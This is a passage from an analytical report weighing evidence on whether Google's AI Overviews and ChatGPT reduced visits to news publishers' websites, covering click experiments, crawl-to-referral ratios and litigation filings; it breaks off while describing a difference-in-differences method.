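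Google generally replies that such evidence often relies on flawed methods, isolated examples or declines that began before the AI features launched (quoted in Tobitt, 2025, *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic*). The last objection has some force against comparisons that go back to 2023, but not against this survey, whose baseline falls almost entirely after the launch.

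The companies outside news had a median loss twice that of the news companies, which also supports DCN's case. A post-election lull should have reduced traffic more at the news companies. AI Overviews would produce the observed pattern, because Google has mostly kept them off searches about hard news, according to the Reuters Institute, but not off searches for recipes and health advice. Only seven companies were outside news, so a couple of unusual cases could have shifted their median, but the result is more informative than the overall 10 percent fall.

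A company that gets 31 percent of its visits from search would lose about 3 percent of its visits if its Google referrals fell by 10 percent. That is still a small loss compared with the one DCN reported to the court.

### Causes other than AI

Facebook sent publishers far fewer readers, and most of the drop came before Google launched its summaries. Axios reported in October 2023 that referrals from Facebook and X had collapsed (*Social media traffic to top news sites craters*, 2023). Referrals kept falling, and Majid (2024) found that Facebook's halved in the year to spring 2024 (*Facebook's referral traffic for publishers down 50% in 12 months*). Facebook had decided to favor videos over news. It began showing more news again in January 2025, and its US referrals rose 23 percent in the year to November, but its worldwide referrals were still 43 percent below their May 2023 level.

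This happened during DCN's two-year period. Readers who arrive from Facebook often visit only once, so losing them would lower a count of unique visitors. The size of the drop depends on the publisher. If a site got a tenth of its visitors from Facebook in 2023 and lost 43 percent of them, its audience fell by about 4 percent. A site that relied on viral headlines would have lost much more.

The 2024 election matters less here, since DCN compared the years on either side of it. Google's changes to its search rankings are harder to rule out as a cause. Zhao and Berman note that Google released a major ranking update in August 2024 and substantially expanded AI Overviews in the same month. Either change could have caused a site to lose half its Google traffic that autumn, and its monthly visit counts wouldn't show which. To separate the two effects, someone would have to show AI Overviews to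 some searchers and hide them from others without changing the rankings.

Later data make a larger role for AI more plausible. *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) reported that the share of Google desktop searches with an AI Overview rose from 25.8 percent in July 2025 to 39.4 percent in June 2026. Over nearly the same period, visits to the ten biggest news sites fell 15 percent. The election can't explain that decline, because the period began well after it and ended during the midterm campaigns, when interest in news usually rises. But the decline came after the period DCN described, and search visits to the ten sites fell 16 percent, only slightly more than total visits.

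The evidence for competition from video and independent writers is weaker. Axios (2025) links a fall of about 30 percent in social media referrals over three years to short videos, which leave less room for posts with links. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 280 media leaders, 70 percent worried that creators and influencers were taking attention from publishers, but this figure doesn't measure lost readers. Substack's measured traffic rose by about 61 million monthly visits between July 2023 and July 2026, equal to roughly 6 percent of what the other 49 sites in the top 50 lost.

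Paywalls seem to have had little effect on traffic across the industry. Search Engine Land (2025) listed them among the pressures on news traffic and noted that the BBC fell five places in the US rankings in July 2025, as it introduced one. But a year later, the BBC's US visits were 3 percent higher than in July 2023. A paywall can reduce one publisher's visits, but nobody has shown that new paywalls account for a noticeable part of the overall decline.

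### Revenue at individual companies

DCN's members get 78 percent of their digital revenue from advertising, Kint wrote in the 2025 article on the survey, so a large and lasting loss of readers ought to show up in their accounts. At some companies it does. PPC Land reports that total revenue at USA Today Co. fell 8.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and digital advertising fell 9.2 percent. Visits to USA Today's site had gone from 203.5 million in November 2024 to 89.9 million in July 2026, a drop of 56 percent. Even there, revenue fell far less than traffic did. (The company also owns many local newspapers, so the comparison is loose.)

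The New York Times has done much better. Its digital advertising revenue grew 20 percent in 2025, to $410.6 million, according to Digiday, and the company reported a further rise of 20.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Its site had almost exactly as many visits in July 2026 as three years earlier, so the Times must have earned more from each visit or sold more advertising in places the visit count leaves out.

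Revenue at Ziff Davis, which depends more on search, grew 3.5 percent in 2025. But the company bought CNET during 2024, so its 2025 revenue included a full year of CNET's revenue and its 2024 revenue only a few months. Revenue from the sites it already owned may have grown more slowly, or fallen.

In August 2026, Ziff Davis reported a $54.8 million impairment. A company records an impairment when it no longer expects an asset to earn enough to justify its value on the books. This can be an early sign of trouble, since expectations can fall before revenue does. But it can also happen because the company overpaid for the asset or interest rates rose, so the amount alone doesn't show that AI, let alone ChatGPT, was the cause.

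Like People Inc., other publishers have found income that doesn't depend on visits. Adweek's *Newsweek's Traffic Fell 75%. Its Revenue Is Rising Anyway* (2026) reported that Newsweek was on pace to pass $100 million in revenue, thanks to advertising technology, events and a rankings business. Digiday's *As Google traffic ebbs, some publishers see social platforms as real revenue* describes publishers trying to earn money on social platforms to make up for lost readers and advertising on their own sites.

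The Times and Ziff Davis are the two news plaintiffs whose shares trade publicly, so their results are the easiest to check. Both companies grew in 2025, though they might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The revenue decline that DCN described to the court did not occur at either company that year.

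## Studies of clicks when Google shows an AI summary

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of Google's AI summaries by recording what people do after individual searches. The best of these studies find that a summary cuts clicks to outside websites by about 40 percent when it appears. But only some of a publisher's visits come from search, and only some searches have a summary, so summaries probably explain between a tenth and a fifth of a 25 percent decline in visits.

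### Pew's browsing records

In July 2025, Pew Research Center published an analysis of how 900 US adults used Google. They belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by postal address, and they let software record their browsing throughout March 2025. They made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18 percent of their searches produced an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

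People clicked a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to pages with one. They also stopped browsing more often after seeing a summary (26 percent of visits, against 16 percent).

Summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google doesn't add them to searches at random. Pew found them more often on long queries, questions, and queries with both a noun and a verb. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might get the answer from the preview text under the first link and never click, while someone who types "cnn" almost certainly wants to open CNN's site. If summaries mostly appear on searches like the one about ounces, pages with summaries would get fewer clicks even if everyone ignored the summaries.

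After Pew's researchers adjusted for the features of the query and each panelist's general tendency to click, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared, although the gap was smaller for longer queries. The researchers couldn't adjust for what the searcher wanted, and they make no claim about whether the summaries caused the difference.

Another weakness is that Pew collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the panelists' searches, by which time Google might have added or removed a summary. Some searches may therefore have been put in the wrong group, which usually makes the difference between groups look smaller than it is. The delay may also help explain why Pew's click rates are so low, since a click on a result counted only if the link was still on the page in April. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology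 and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

### The randomized experiment

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), the economists Agarwal and Sen dealt with the selection problem by randomly choosing who would see summaries. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks in January and February 2026.

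It also assigned each of the 1,065 participants to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95 percent of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search.

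The main outcome was the number of clicks per search to outside websites, not counting ads. It included clicks on links inside the summary, so the result already accounts for any readers who reached a source through the summary.

In the April draft, people who saw summaries clicked 0.38 times per search, 38 percent less than the 0.61 clicks among people whose summaries were hidden on the same kind of search. A June revision, based on 68,089 searches, put the averages at 0.37 and 0.62, a reduction of 39.8 percent. The share of searches that ended without a click to an outside site rose from 54 percent with summaries hidden to 73 percent with summaries shown. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

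The 39.8 percent figure applies only to searches that trigger a summary, which made up about 41 percent of the searches in the revised data. The abstract of Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, includes the qualifier "conditional on appearing". Across all searches, the April draft shows a fall from 0.64 clicks to 0.52, or 19 percent. Some of that is probably chance, because the control group clicked slightly less even on searches without a summary. Without that difference, the overall loss is about 15 percent.

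The experiment also gives an idea of how far Pew's comparison could mislead. With summaries hidden, people clicked an average of 0.61 times per search that would have triggered a summary and 0.66 times per search that would not. Pew's method, applied to the control group alone, gives a gap of 40 percent (0.38 clicks with a summary against 0.63 without), while comparing the randomly assigned groups gives 38 percent. Differences between the two kinds of search therefore seem to account for little of the gap, at least among these participants.

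A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is too uncertain to state as precisely as 39.8 percent. Among the 713 people in the two main groups who stayed for the full two weeks, those without summaries made 7.56 more clicks per person on the affected searches than the control group's average of 15.95, with a standard error of 2.03. This means summaries cut clicks by 32 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 18 to 42 percent. The estimate is lower than 38 percent because the people without summaries also searched a little less. The study's registration, Agarwal and Sen (2026), *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, lists a planned sample of about 1,500 participants, which would have given a narrower range.

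Unlike DCN, the two economists have no obvious stake in the result. They report no conflicts of interest, and their funding came from the Indian School of Business, where Agarwal works. The larger problem is that their participants may not represent everyone else. They all agreed to let researchers track them, and they all used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the effect on phones could be larger or smaller.

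The experiment also counted clicks to all kinds of websites, and news publishers may lose a smaller share than the average site. PPC Land reports that clicks clearly fell for informational searches, which were 71 percent of the total, but that the researchers couldn't detect an effect for navigational searches, in which people look for a particular site. A reader who types "new york times" into Google probably still clicks through to the newspaper, and that visit counts as search traffic.

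AI Mode seems to send even fewer readers to other sites. People in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. But many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension, so those who remained may not be typical. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the result as exploratory.

### A second experiment and the Wikipedia study

Stephanie Wang and four colleagues published another randomized experiment in August 2026. According to Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, it also found that clicks fell by about 40 percent on searches with a summary. The similar result makes it less likely that the first experiment's finding was due to chance.

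*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies what happened to Wikipedia's traffic when Google introduced the summaries, which an experiment with a browser extension can't show. Google made AI Overviews standard in the US in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. The paper therefore compares search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024. It repeats the comparison with the French versions.

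After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 percent relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. The effect looks much smaller than 39.8 percent mainly because it is an average over all search visits, including many that the summaries couldn't have affected. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits would have fallen by about 13 percent (5.14 ÷ 0.40), close to the experiment's 15 percent for all searches. The true American figure is probably lower, because Google brought the summaries to other countries later in 2024.

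This evidence is weaker than the experiments. It depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would have followed the same trend if Google had changed nothing, but the two had already diverged slightly in some months before May. The researchers calculated that later differences of this sort could account for their result only if they were more than 40 percent as large as the biggest earlier one. Google also disputes their measure of referrals, as Southern (2026) notes in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

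Search consultants have reported larger effects, but without random assignment. PPC Land cites Seer Interactive, which found that on searches with summaries, the click rate for unpaid results fell 61 percent between June 2024 and September 2025. The click rate for ads on the same searches fell 68 percent. Agarwal and Sen detected no effect on ad clicks, so something besides the summaries may have been reducing clicks among Seer's clients.

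*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions a more extreme case, The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell 90 percent. A 40 percent cut in clicks can't produce a fall that large, even if every visit to a site comes from a search with a summary. Either the summaries affected this blog far more than average, or the blog also had other problems, such as a lower search ranking.

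### Google's reply

Google argues that summaries make searching easier, so people may search more and visit more websites overall. Nick Fox, one of its senior executives, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

Agarwal and Sen found no detectable change in the number of searches. Over two weeks, people without summaries made about five fewer searches than the control group, which averaged 98, but the standard error was 8.57. The data are therefore compatible with summaries increasing searches by a fifth. The control group still made fewer clicks per person, even counting clicks from any extra searches.

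Google has a better case about long-term effects, which a two-week experiment can't test. Summaries might keep people on Google who would otherwise have moved to ChatGPT, and Google might send publishers more readers than ChatGPT would.

Google's other argument is that clicks made after seeing a summary are "higher-quality clicks", in the words of Liz Reid, who runs its search product. If summaries mostly eliminated visits from people who would have glanced at a page and left, publishers would lose less than the click counts suggest. The remaining visitors would also look more engaged on average.

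The June revision tested Google's claim with three measures: how often people pressed the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. None differed meaningfully between the groups. This is good evidence against the claim, although the researchers didn't measure whether visitors subscribed, bought anything or earned the publisher ad revenue.

Liu found that hardly any websites left AI Overviews after August 31, 2026, when any site became able to do so without losing its place in ordinary search results. This might seem to support Google. A week after the option opened, Google's summaries still cited more than 99.5 percent of the sites Liu checked that block AI crawlers, and by mid-November there was still no sign of sites leaving.

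If a publisher withdraws from AI summaries, Google can still show a summary written from other sites. The publisher then loses the few clicks it was getting from the summary's links, which supplied about 8 percent of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. Staying in the summaries can therefore be the right choice even for a publisher that is much worse off because they exist.

### How much of a 25 percent decline this could explain

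The effect on a publisher's total visits is the product of three numbers:

Loss of visits = share of visits from search × share of searches with a summary × cut in clicks

If a publisher gets 40 percent of its visits from search, and 30 percent of those searches show an AI summary, a 39.8 percent cut in clicks from searches with a summary would reduce its total visits by about 4.8 percent (0.40 × 0.30 × 0.398).

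Better values are available for the first two numbers. Search supplied an average of 31 percent of visits to Press Gazette's 50 top news sites in July 2023, before AI Overviews launched. The share of searches with a summary has risen quickly, from 18 percent in Pew's data for March 2025 to 25.8 percent in Comscore's desktop data for July 2025, 41 percent in the experiment in early 2026, and 43 percent in the Similarweb data that Liu cites for July 2026. The table uses a cut of 39.8 percent throughout.

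| Share of searches with a summary | Visits from search | Loss of visits | Part of a 25% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (March 2025) | 31% | 2.2% | 9% |
| 25.8% (July 2025) | 31% | 3.2% | 13% |
| 30% (illustrative) | 40% | 4.8% | 19% |
| 41% (early 2026) | 31% | 5.1% | 20% |
| 43% (July 2026) | 40% | 6.8% | 27% |

DCN's comparison ended in 2025, so the most plausible loss is 2 to 5 percent of visits, depending on which months DCN used. Uncertainty about the cut in clicks makes less difference than the choice of months. With the July 2025 values, cuts of 18 and 42 percent give losses of 1.4 and 3.4 percent.

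Even if every search had a summary, a site that gets 31 percent of its visits from search would lose only about 12 percent of its total visits, or about half of a 25 percent decline. But the formula leaves out indirect losses, such as later direct visits by people who would first have found the site through Google.

Some publishers' losses also differ greatly from the average. A newspaper's loss may be below the range in the table, since summaries seldom appear on searches about hard news. A health site could lose far more. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit that found AI Overviews on 84 percent of searches about baby care and pregnancy. A site on those subjects that got 70 percent of its visits from search would lose 23 percent of its total visits (0.70 × 0.84 × 0.398). If DCN's list contains many sites like that, summaries could explain much more of the decline.

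DCN's figure is for unique visitors. That number can fall by less than the number of visits, because a person who skips one click may come another day. Suppose summaries appear on 41 percent of searches and prevent 39.8 percent of the clicks on those searches. Someone who would have visited once in a month through search then has a 16 percent chance of dropping out of the count (0.41 × 0.398). For someone who would have visited twice, the chance is under 3 percent, because both visits have to disappear.

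A site with mostly one-off visitors can lose a larger share of its visitors than of its visits. In the extreme case, where every visitor came once and through search, the number of visitors would fall by 16 percent, well below 25 percent. This estimate also assumes more summaries than Google showed in most of 2025.

### From Google to ChatGPT

This evidence would be most useful in a case against Google. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolized search, declined to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) quotes his explanation that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". The experiments now supply some of the missing evidence, but they measure the effect of Google's summaries, which OpenAI doesn't control.

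The 39.8 percent figure shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT. Everyone in the experiment had already searched Google, and the only difference was whether a summary appeared above the links, so the people whose summaries were hidden show what the others would have done without them. ChatGPT has no such comparison group, and someone who asks it to rewrite a cover letter probably wasn't about to visit a publisher's site.

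*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches, in US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. The difference doesn't measure how many readers websites lost to ChatGPT, because many ChatGPT sessions don't involve the web and one session can contain several questions.

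ChatGPT also had far fewer users than Google during DCN's period. In the same records, its monthly reach peaked at about 8 percent of active households, while Google's stayed near 49 percent. Even if ChatGPT took more visits from publishers per question than Google's summaries did, it could have taken fewer in total.

Google's summaries reduce the loss of clicks that can be attributed to ChatGPT. In the experiment, an average search produced 0.64 clicks with summaries hidden and 0.52 with Google as it normally is. When a person asks ChatGPT instead of searching Google, other websites therefore lose about 0.52 clicks, minus any that ChatGPT sends them. They would have lost the other 0.12 to Google anyway.

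## ChatGPT's web retrieval and the readers it sends back

ChatGPT sends publishers very few readers. In July 2026, all chatbots together supplied about 0.2 percent of visits to The New York Times. But a low number of referrals doesn't show how many readers a publisher has lost, and neither do most of the figures the two sides cite about ChatGPT's use of the web.

### How Browse answers a question

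In its motion, OpenAI describes Browse as an imitation of how a person looks something up. Together with PPC Land's account of the motion, this gives five steps:

1. A user asks a question, such as "when does MoMA open today". ChatGPT turns it into a search query with some added context, such as "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026".
2. ChatGPT sends the query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which returns links with a short snippet of text from each page. The snippets come from an index that Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, has already built.
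3. ChatGPT uses the snippets to decide which pages might be relevant.
4. It requests those pages from the publishers' servers and selects an excerpt from each. The user doesn't see the excerpts.
5. It combines facts from several pages into an answer with links to the sources. The model limits how many words of the answer can come from any one source.

A publisher can lose a visit at the first step, when someone asks ChatGPT instead of using a search engine or opening the publisher's site, and can gain one only if the user clicks a link at the last step. The request in step 4 reaches the publisher's server, but it comes from a bot called ChatGPT-User rather than a reader who could see ads or buy a subscription.

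OpenAI's brief reproduces a real exchange from September 26, 2024, in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. Without ChatGPT, the user might have opened a newspaper's site or a weather site, or read the answer on Google's results page without opening either. The newspaper's records look the same whether or not ChatGPT replaced a visit to its site.

### Copies that never involve the publisher's server

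OpenAI says that over 96 percent of the allegedly infringing copies that the news plaintiffs attribute to Browse are only Bing search results. In those cases, ChatGPT received a link and a snippet, used the snippet to assess the page's relevance, and never requested the page from the publisher's site.

A snippet is much shorter than an article, which helps OpenAI on the question of how much it copied but much less on the question of lost readers. If ChatGPT passes over a Chicago Tribune article and answers from another site, the user gets an answer without visiting the Tribune. The same can happen if the Tribune's snippet contains the fact the user wanted. In both cases, the Tribune's server has no record of the user's question.

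The 96 percent is a share of alleged copies, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT wrote 96 percent of its answers without opening a page. For example, if Bing returns ten results for one question and ChatGPT opens two, 80 percent of the copies are snippets only, although the answer draws on two full pages.

The 96 percent figure would require ChatGPT to open only one result in 25. That seems low for a tool that has to read pages to answer questions. One possible reason is that publishers were blocking it. OpenAI announced the ChatGPT-User bot in March 2023 and explained how to refuse it in robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the bot. In April 2024 it added a "hard block", in which the server rejects the bot's requests. The Intercept blocked the bot in January 2024. According to a Reuters Institute count that OpenAI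 cites, 48 percent of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

A block on ChatGPT-User stops step 4 but not step 2, because the snippets come from Microsoft. So some of the plaintiffs' snippet-only copies may come from searches in which ChatGPT would have opened the page if it had not been blocked. To keep its snippets from ChatGPT too, a publisher would have to restrict what Bing could index or show, and might lose readers who find it through ordinary Bing searches.

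### Pages crawled for each reader sent

The news plaintiffs also cite the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's bots fetch for each visitor it sends back. Their figures come from the chief executive of Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites and filters out unwanted bots, so it can see both the crawling and the clicks. Google fetched two pages per visitor in 2015. By June 2025, Google fetched 18 and OpenAI fetched 1,500.

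Cloudflare has concluded from these numbers that getting traffic from OpenAI is 750 times harder than it was from the old Google. The figure is 1,500 divided by two, but publishers don't earn visits by being crawled. If OpenAI halved its crawling, traffic would become "twice as easy" to get by this measure, yet publishers would gain no readers.

OpenAI's ratio has been lower in Cloudflare's later data. Cloudflare put it at 887 for the first week of August 2025. The most recent figure is 782 for October 2026, which SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) took from Cloudflare's public data service, Radar. (SEOmator sells tools for search marketing.)

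That October figure was more than double what it had been earlier in the year, but SEOmator attributes most of the rise to a change in how browsers report clicks from ChatGPT. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* gives the ratio of page requests by a company's bots to page visits referred by its services. Radar identifies referrals by the Referer header, in which the browser names the page where the reader clicked. As PPC Land points out, browsers and apps don't have to send this header. When ChatGPT's links stopped carrying this information, Radar no longer counted the readers who clicked on them, so OpenAI's ratio rose even though those readers still arrived.

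Cloudflare has a second measure with the same name. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare opened a dashboard for paying customers in July 2026 that counts referrals using UTM tags, which are labels in a link's address. The tags can identify a click that has no Referer header, so the two measures can give different results for the same site.

Journalists and marketers often quote the ratios without saying which version they mean. Search Engine Journal found seven values for the AI company Anthropic, from 2,237 to 70,900, all attributed to Cloudflare and published within about 13 months. Two were for the same month but differed by a factor of about 17. Writers also mix up dates. PPC Land credits the July 2026 dashboard with ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000, but Cloudflare had reported the same two numbers for Perplexity and Anthropic in August 2025.

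Even a perfectly measured ratio would combine two kinds of copying that the court may treat differently. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material, and ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot for Browse. GPTBot's share of all AI crawling had risen from 4.7 to 11.7 percent by the summer of 2025, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. Such growth raises OpenAI's ratio without changing how ChatGPT answers questions about the news.

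SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's search and user bots, which handle retrieval, made about a fifth of the company's bot requests in January 2026 and 45 percent in September. Applying the September share to October's ratio of 782 gives about 350 retrieval requests per visitor. This figure is rough because the missing Referer headers inflate it.

Crawling for search, as well as for training, can produce high ratios. Perplexity's ratio rose from 296 in July 2026 to 2,373 in September as its crawler became much more active. A search company has to fetch pages before anyone asks about them, and many of those pages may never appear in an answer.

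The ratio also misses some of what OpenAI obtains. Over 96 percent of the alleged Browse copies are snippets that ChatGPT received from Bing. Microsoft's bot did that crawling, so these copies add nothing to OpenAI's side of the ratio. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the Bing index between 2019 and 2022, and later built and ran a secret crawler for OpenAI. OpenAI had not yet launched Browse in 2022, so the copied index is more relevant to training. The number of pages the crawler fetched is still redacted.

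The ratio's most important limitation is that neither of its numbers measures lost readers. Suppose two AI companies each send a newspaper 100 visitors a month. The first fetches 150,000 of the newspaper's pages to train a model that nobody asks about the news. The second fetches 1,000 pages to answer 20,000 questions from people who would otherwise have visited the newspaper's site. The newspaper loses no readers to the first company, whose ratio is 1,500, and a net 19,900 to the second, whose ratio is 10.

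The figures quoted in court also cover every kind of website. When Cloudflare looked only at news and publishing sites, the companies' ratios were much closer together. Cloudflare also warns in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that changes in crawling can shift the ratio over time, so Google's rise from two to 18 doesn't mean that it sends publishers a ninth of the readers it used to.

### Click rates in Microsoft's chatbot

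Microsoft has better evidence about what readers do. It compared how often people clicked links to the plaintiffs' sites in ordinary Bing search and in Bing Chat, the chatbot it later renamed Copilot. The plaintiffs' brief mentioned this comparison when it first became public on September 4, but the numbers were redacted. On September 17 the publishers refiled the brief with most of the redactions removed.

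Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%*, reports that the click-through rate (the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click) was 87 to 93 percent lower in the chatbot for The Times's sites, 83 to 91 percent lower for the Daily News group's, and 51 to 94 percent lower for Ziff Davis's. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*, give the same overall range for The Times and the Daily News group.

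Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate these losses, so the data are more credible than an estimate by either side's expert. The data are also directly relevant to the publishers' motion, because the publishers now seek judgment on grounding and chatbot answers only against Microsoft.

But the headline on Rijo's article overstates the data. Microsoft compared two products, and people don't choose between them at random. Searches for a newspaper by name, which few people would put to a chatbot, raise the click rate for ordinary Bing, so part of the gap would exist even if the chatbot didn't change anyone's behavior. The same problem turned out to matter little for Google's summaries, but Google decided when those appeared, whereas Microsoft's users chose which product to use.

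A lower click rate also doesn't mean an equal loss of visits. In a Microsoft survey that the publishers cite, only 37.2 percent of Copilot respondents said they would otherwise have used conventional web search.

Suppose a newspaper's link appears in 1,000 chatbot answers. People click it 1 percent of the time in the chatbot and 10 percent of the time in ordinary search, so the chatbot's click rate is 90 percent lower. The newspaper gets 10 visits from the chatbot. If people would otherwise have used a search engine for all 1,000 questions, it would have had 100 visits, so it has lost 90. If they would have done so for only 372, it would have had about 37 visits, so it has lost about 27.

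The second estimate is probably too low for news, because a question whose answer cites a newspaper is more likely than most to have replaced a search. Still, the difference between 27 and 90 shows how much the estimate depends on what people would have done without the chatbot.

The refiled brief has a similar comparison for ChatGPT, in which 87.78 percent of its users visit no outside website during a search, against 26.91 percent for Google. The Google figure looks wrong at first because only 31.1 percent of Google searches in the browsing records that Shi and colleagues studied led to an outside visit, so about 69 percent did not.

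The figures probably differ because the brief's count people and Shi's count individual searches. If each search has a 31.1 percent chance of leading to a visit, the chance of visiting at least one site is 67 percent for someone who makes three searches and 77 percent for someone who makes four. The brief's figure of 73 percent falls between them. In the same way, the 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions that led to a visit would become about 12 percent over two or three sessions, which matches the brief. Both sources may therefore show that people rarely leave ChatGPT for another site, and differ only in what they count.

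People at OpenAI and Microsoft expected chatbots to replace some visits to publishers' sites. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer said users "won't click" links. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots had replaced some visits to the underlying source. These statements are damaging, and Turley's makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT can't replace a publisher's pages. But none of the three said how many visits were lost.

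### How many visits chatbots send

Chatbots seem to account for about 0.3 percent of visits to the top US news sites that Similarweb tracks for Axios, slightly more than their 0.2 percent share at The Times. Both figures include every chatbot, so ChatGPT's own share is a little smaller.

In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review called the traffic that chatbots send to news sites negligible, based on Comscore and Similarweb data. MediaPost reported that ChatGPT sent more visits to websites in January 2026 than a year earlier, though growth stalled for part of that year.

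ChatGPT now shows more links, which is one reason for the growth. According to Similarweb data in Search Engine Journal, 6.8 percent of its US answers included a link to an outside source in May 2026, up from around 1 percent a year before. Readers can't click through to a publisher from the other 93 percent, although many of those answers are to requests that have nothing to do with the web.

The 1 percent figure may be too low. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, estimates that ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day and Google 13.7 billion searches, and finds that Google sends websites 190 times as much traffic as ChatGPT does. If each Google search produces about half a click, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, ChatGPT would send about 36 million visits a day. But 1 percent of 2.5 billion prompts is only 25 million answers with links, so users would have to click more than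 once per linked answer on average, which is very unlikely given what else is known about ChatGPT's users. The Similarweb figure covers only the US, which may explain some of the mismatch.

Ahrefs' data support the finding that ChatGPT's users seldom click. Ahrefs estimates that people make 8.33 Google searches for every search-like question they ask ChatGPT. By that estimate, Google, which sends 190 times as much traffic, sends about 23 times as many visits per question, so Ahrefs puts ChatGPT's click rate 96 percent below Google's. TollBit, a marketplace where AI companies pay publishers for access, found almost the same gap, 95.7 percent, for AI search bots in early 2025.

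Visits from chatbots may be worth more than most. Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* bases the claim in its title on an analysis of more than 1,200 publisher and news sites. A visitor "converts" by doing something the site wants, such as signing up. Microsoft is a defendant and has an interest in this finding, but even if it is right, the effect is small. A source that supplies 0.2 percent of visits, and whose visitors convert at three times the usual rate, supplies about 0.6 percent of conversions.

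Publishers' software may also miss some visits from ChatGPT, especially since ChatGPT's links stopped carrying a Referer header. If the software missed half of all chatbot referrals, The Times's true share would be 0.4 percent, still far too small to make up for a large decline elsewhere.

Ahrefs' volumes give a rough estimate of the search visits that publishers lose to ChatGPT. If every search-like question to ChatGPT would otherwise have gone to Google, Google would have had 12 percent more searches (1 ÷ 8.33). A publisher that gets 30 percent of its visits from search, like the average site in Press Gazette's top 50, would have had about 3.6 percent more visits (0.30 × 0.12). Subtracting the 0.2 or 0.3 percent that chatbots send back leaves a loss of a little over 3 percent. If only 37.2 percent of the questions would have been searches, as in Microsoft's survey, the loss is about 1 percent.

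These estimates assume that a question to ChatGPT would otherwise have led the reader to a publisher as often as an average Google search does. This probably overstates the traffic publishers lost, because many Google searches are for a particular site by name, and ChatGPT rarely replaces those.

However, the estimates leave out people who used to open a news site or app directly and now ask ChatGPT instead. They can't be identified from counts of searches, crawls or referrals, only by following the same people before and after they start using ChatGPT, as OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, did.

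## Studies of whether ChatGPT reduces visits to publishers

Avi Goldfarb, a University of Toronto economist retained by OpenAI, studied whether people visit the news plaintiffs' websites less after they start using ChatGPT, and found no effect. His study is the closest evidence in the case on whether ChatGPT reduces visits to the plaintiffs' sites. It is compatible with DCN's figure, since visits can fall by a quarter for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. But the strength of his finding depends on how small a loss he could have detected, and that number isn't in the public version of OpenAI's brief.

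### Goldfarb's analysis

According to OpenAI's brief description, Goldfarb used data on individual users to see how adopting ChatGPT affected their visits to the sites of The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis. He had too little of this data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he analyzed their sites' overall traffic. OpenAI says he found no effect in either analysis.

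The public brief leaves out the data's source, the months covered, the number of people included and the size of the estimated effect. Redactions also hide what the plaintiffs' own expert said about their traffic since ChatGPT's launch. The Times's traffic presumably rose, because PPC Land reports that DCN's Jason Kint took OpenAI to be arguing that "Times traffic is up".

The brief doesn't name Goldfarb's method. Economists usually answer this kind of question with a comparison called difference-in-differences. They find the month in which each person started using ChatGPT and count that person's visits to a site before and after. They do the same for people who hadn't started, and subtract one change from the other:

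Effect of ChatGPT = change in adopters' visits − change in other people's visits

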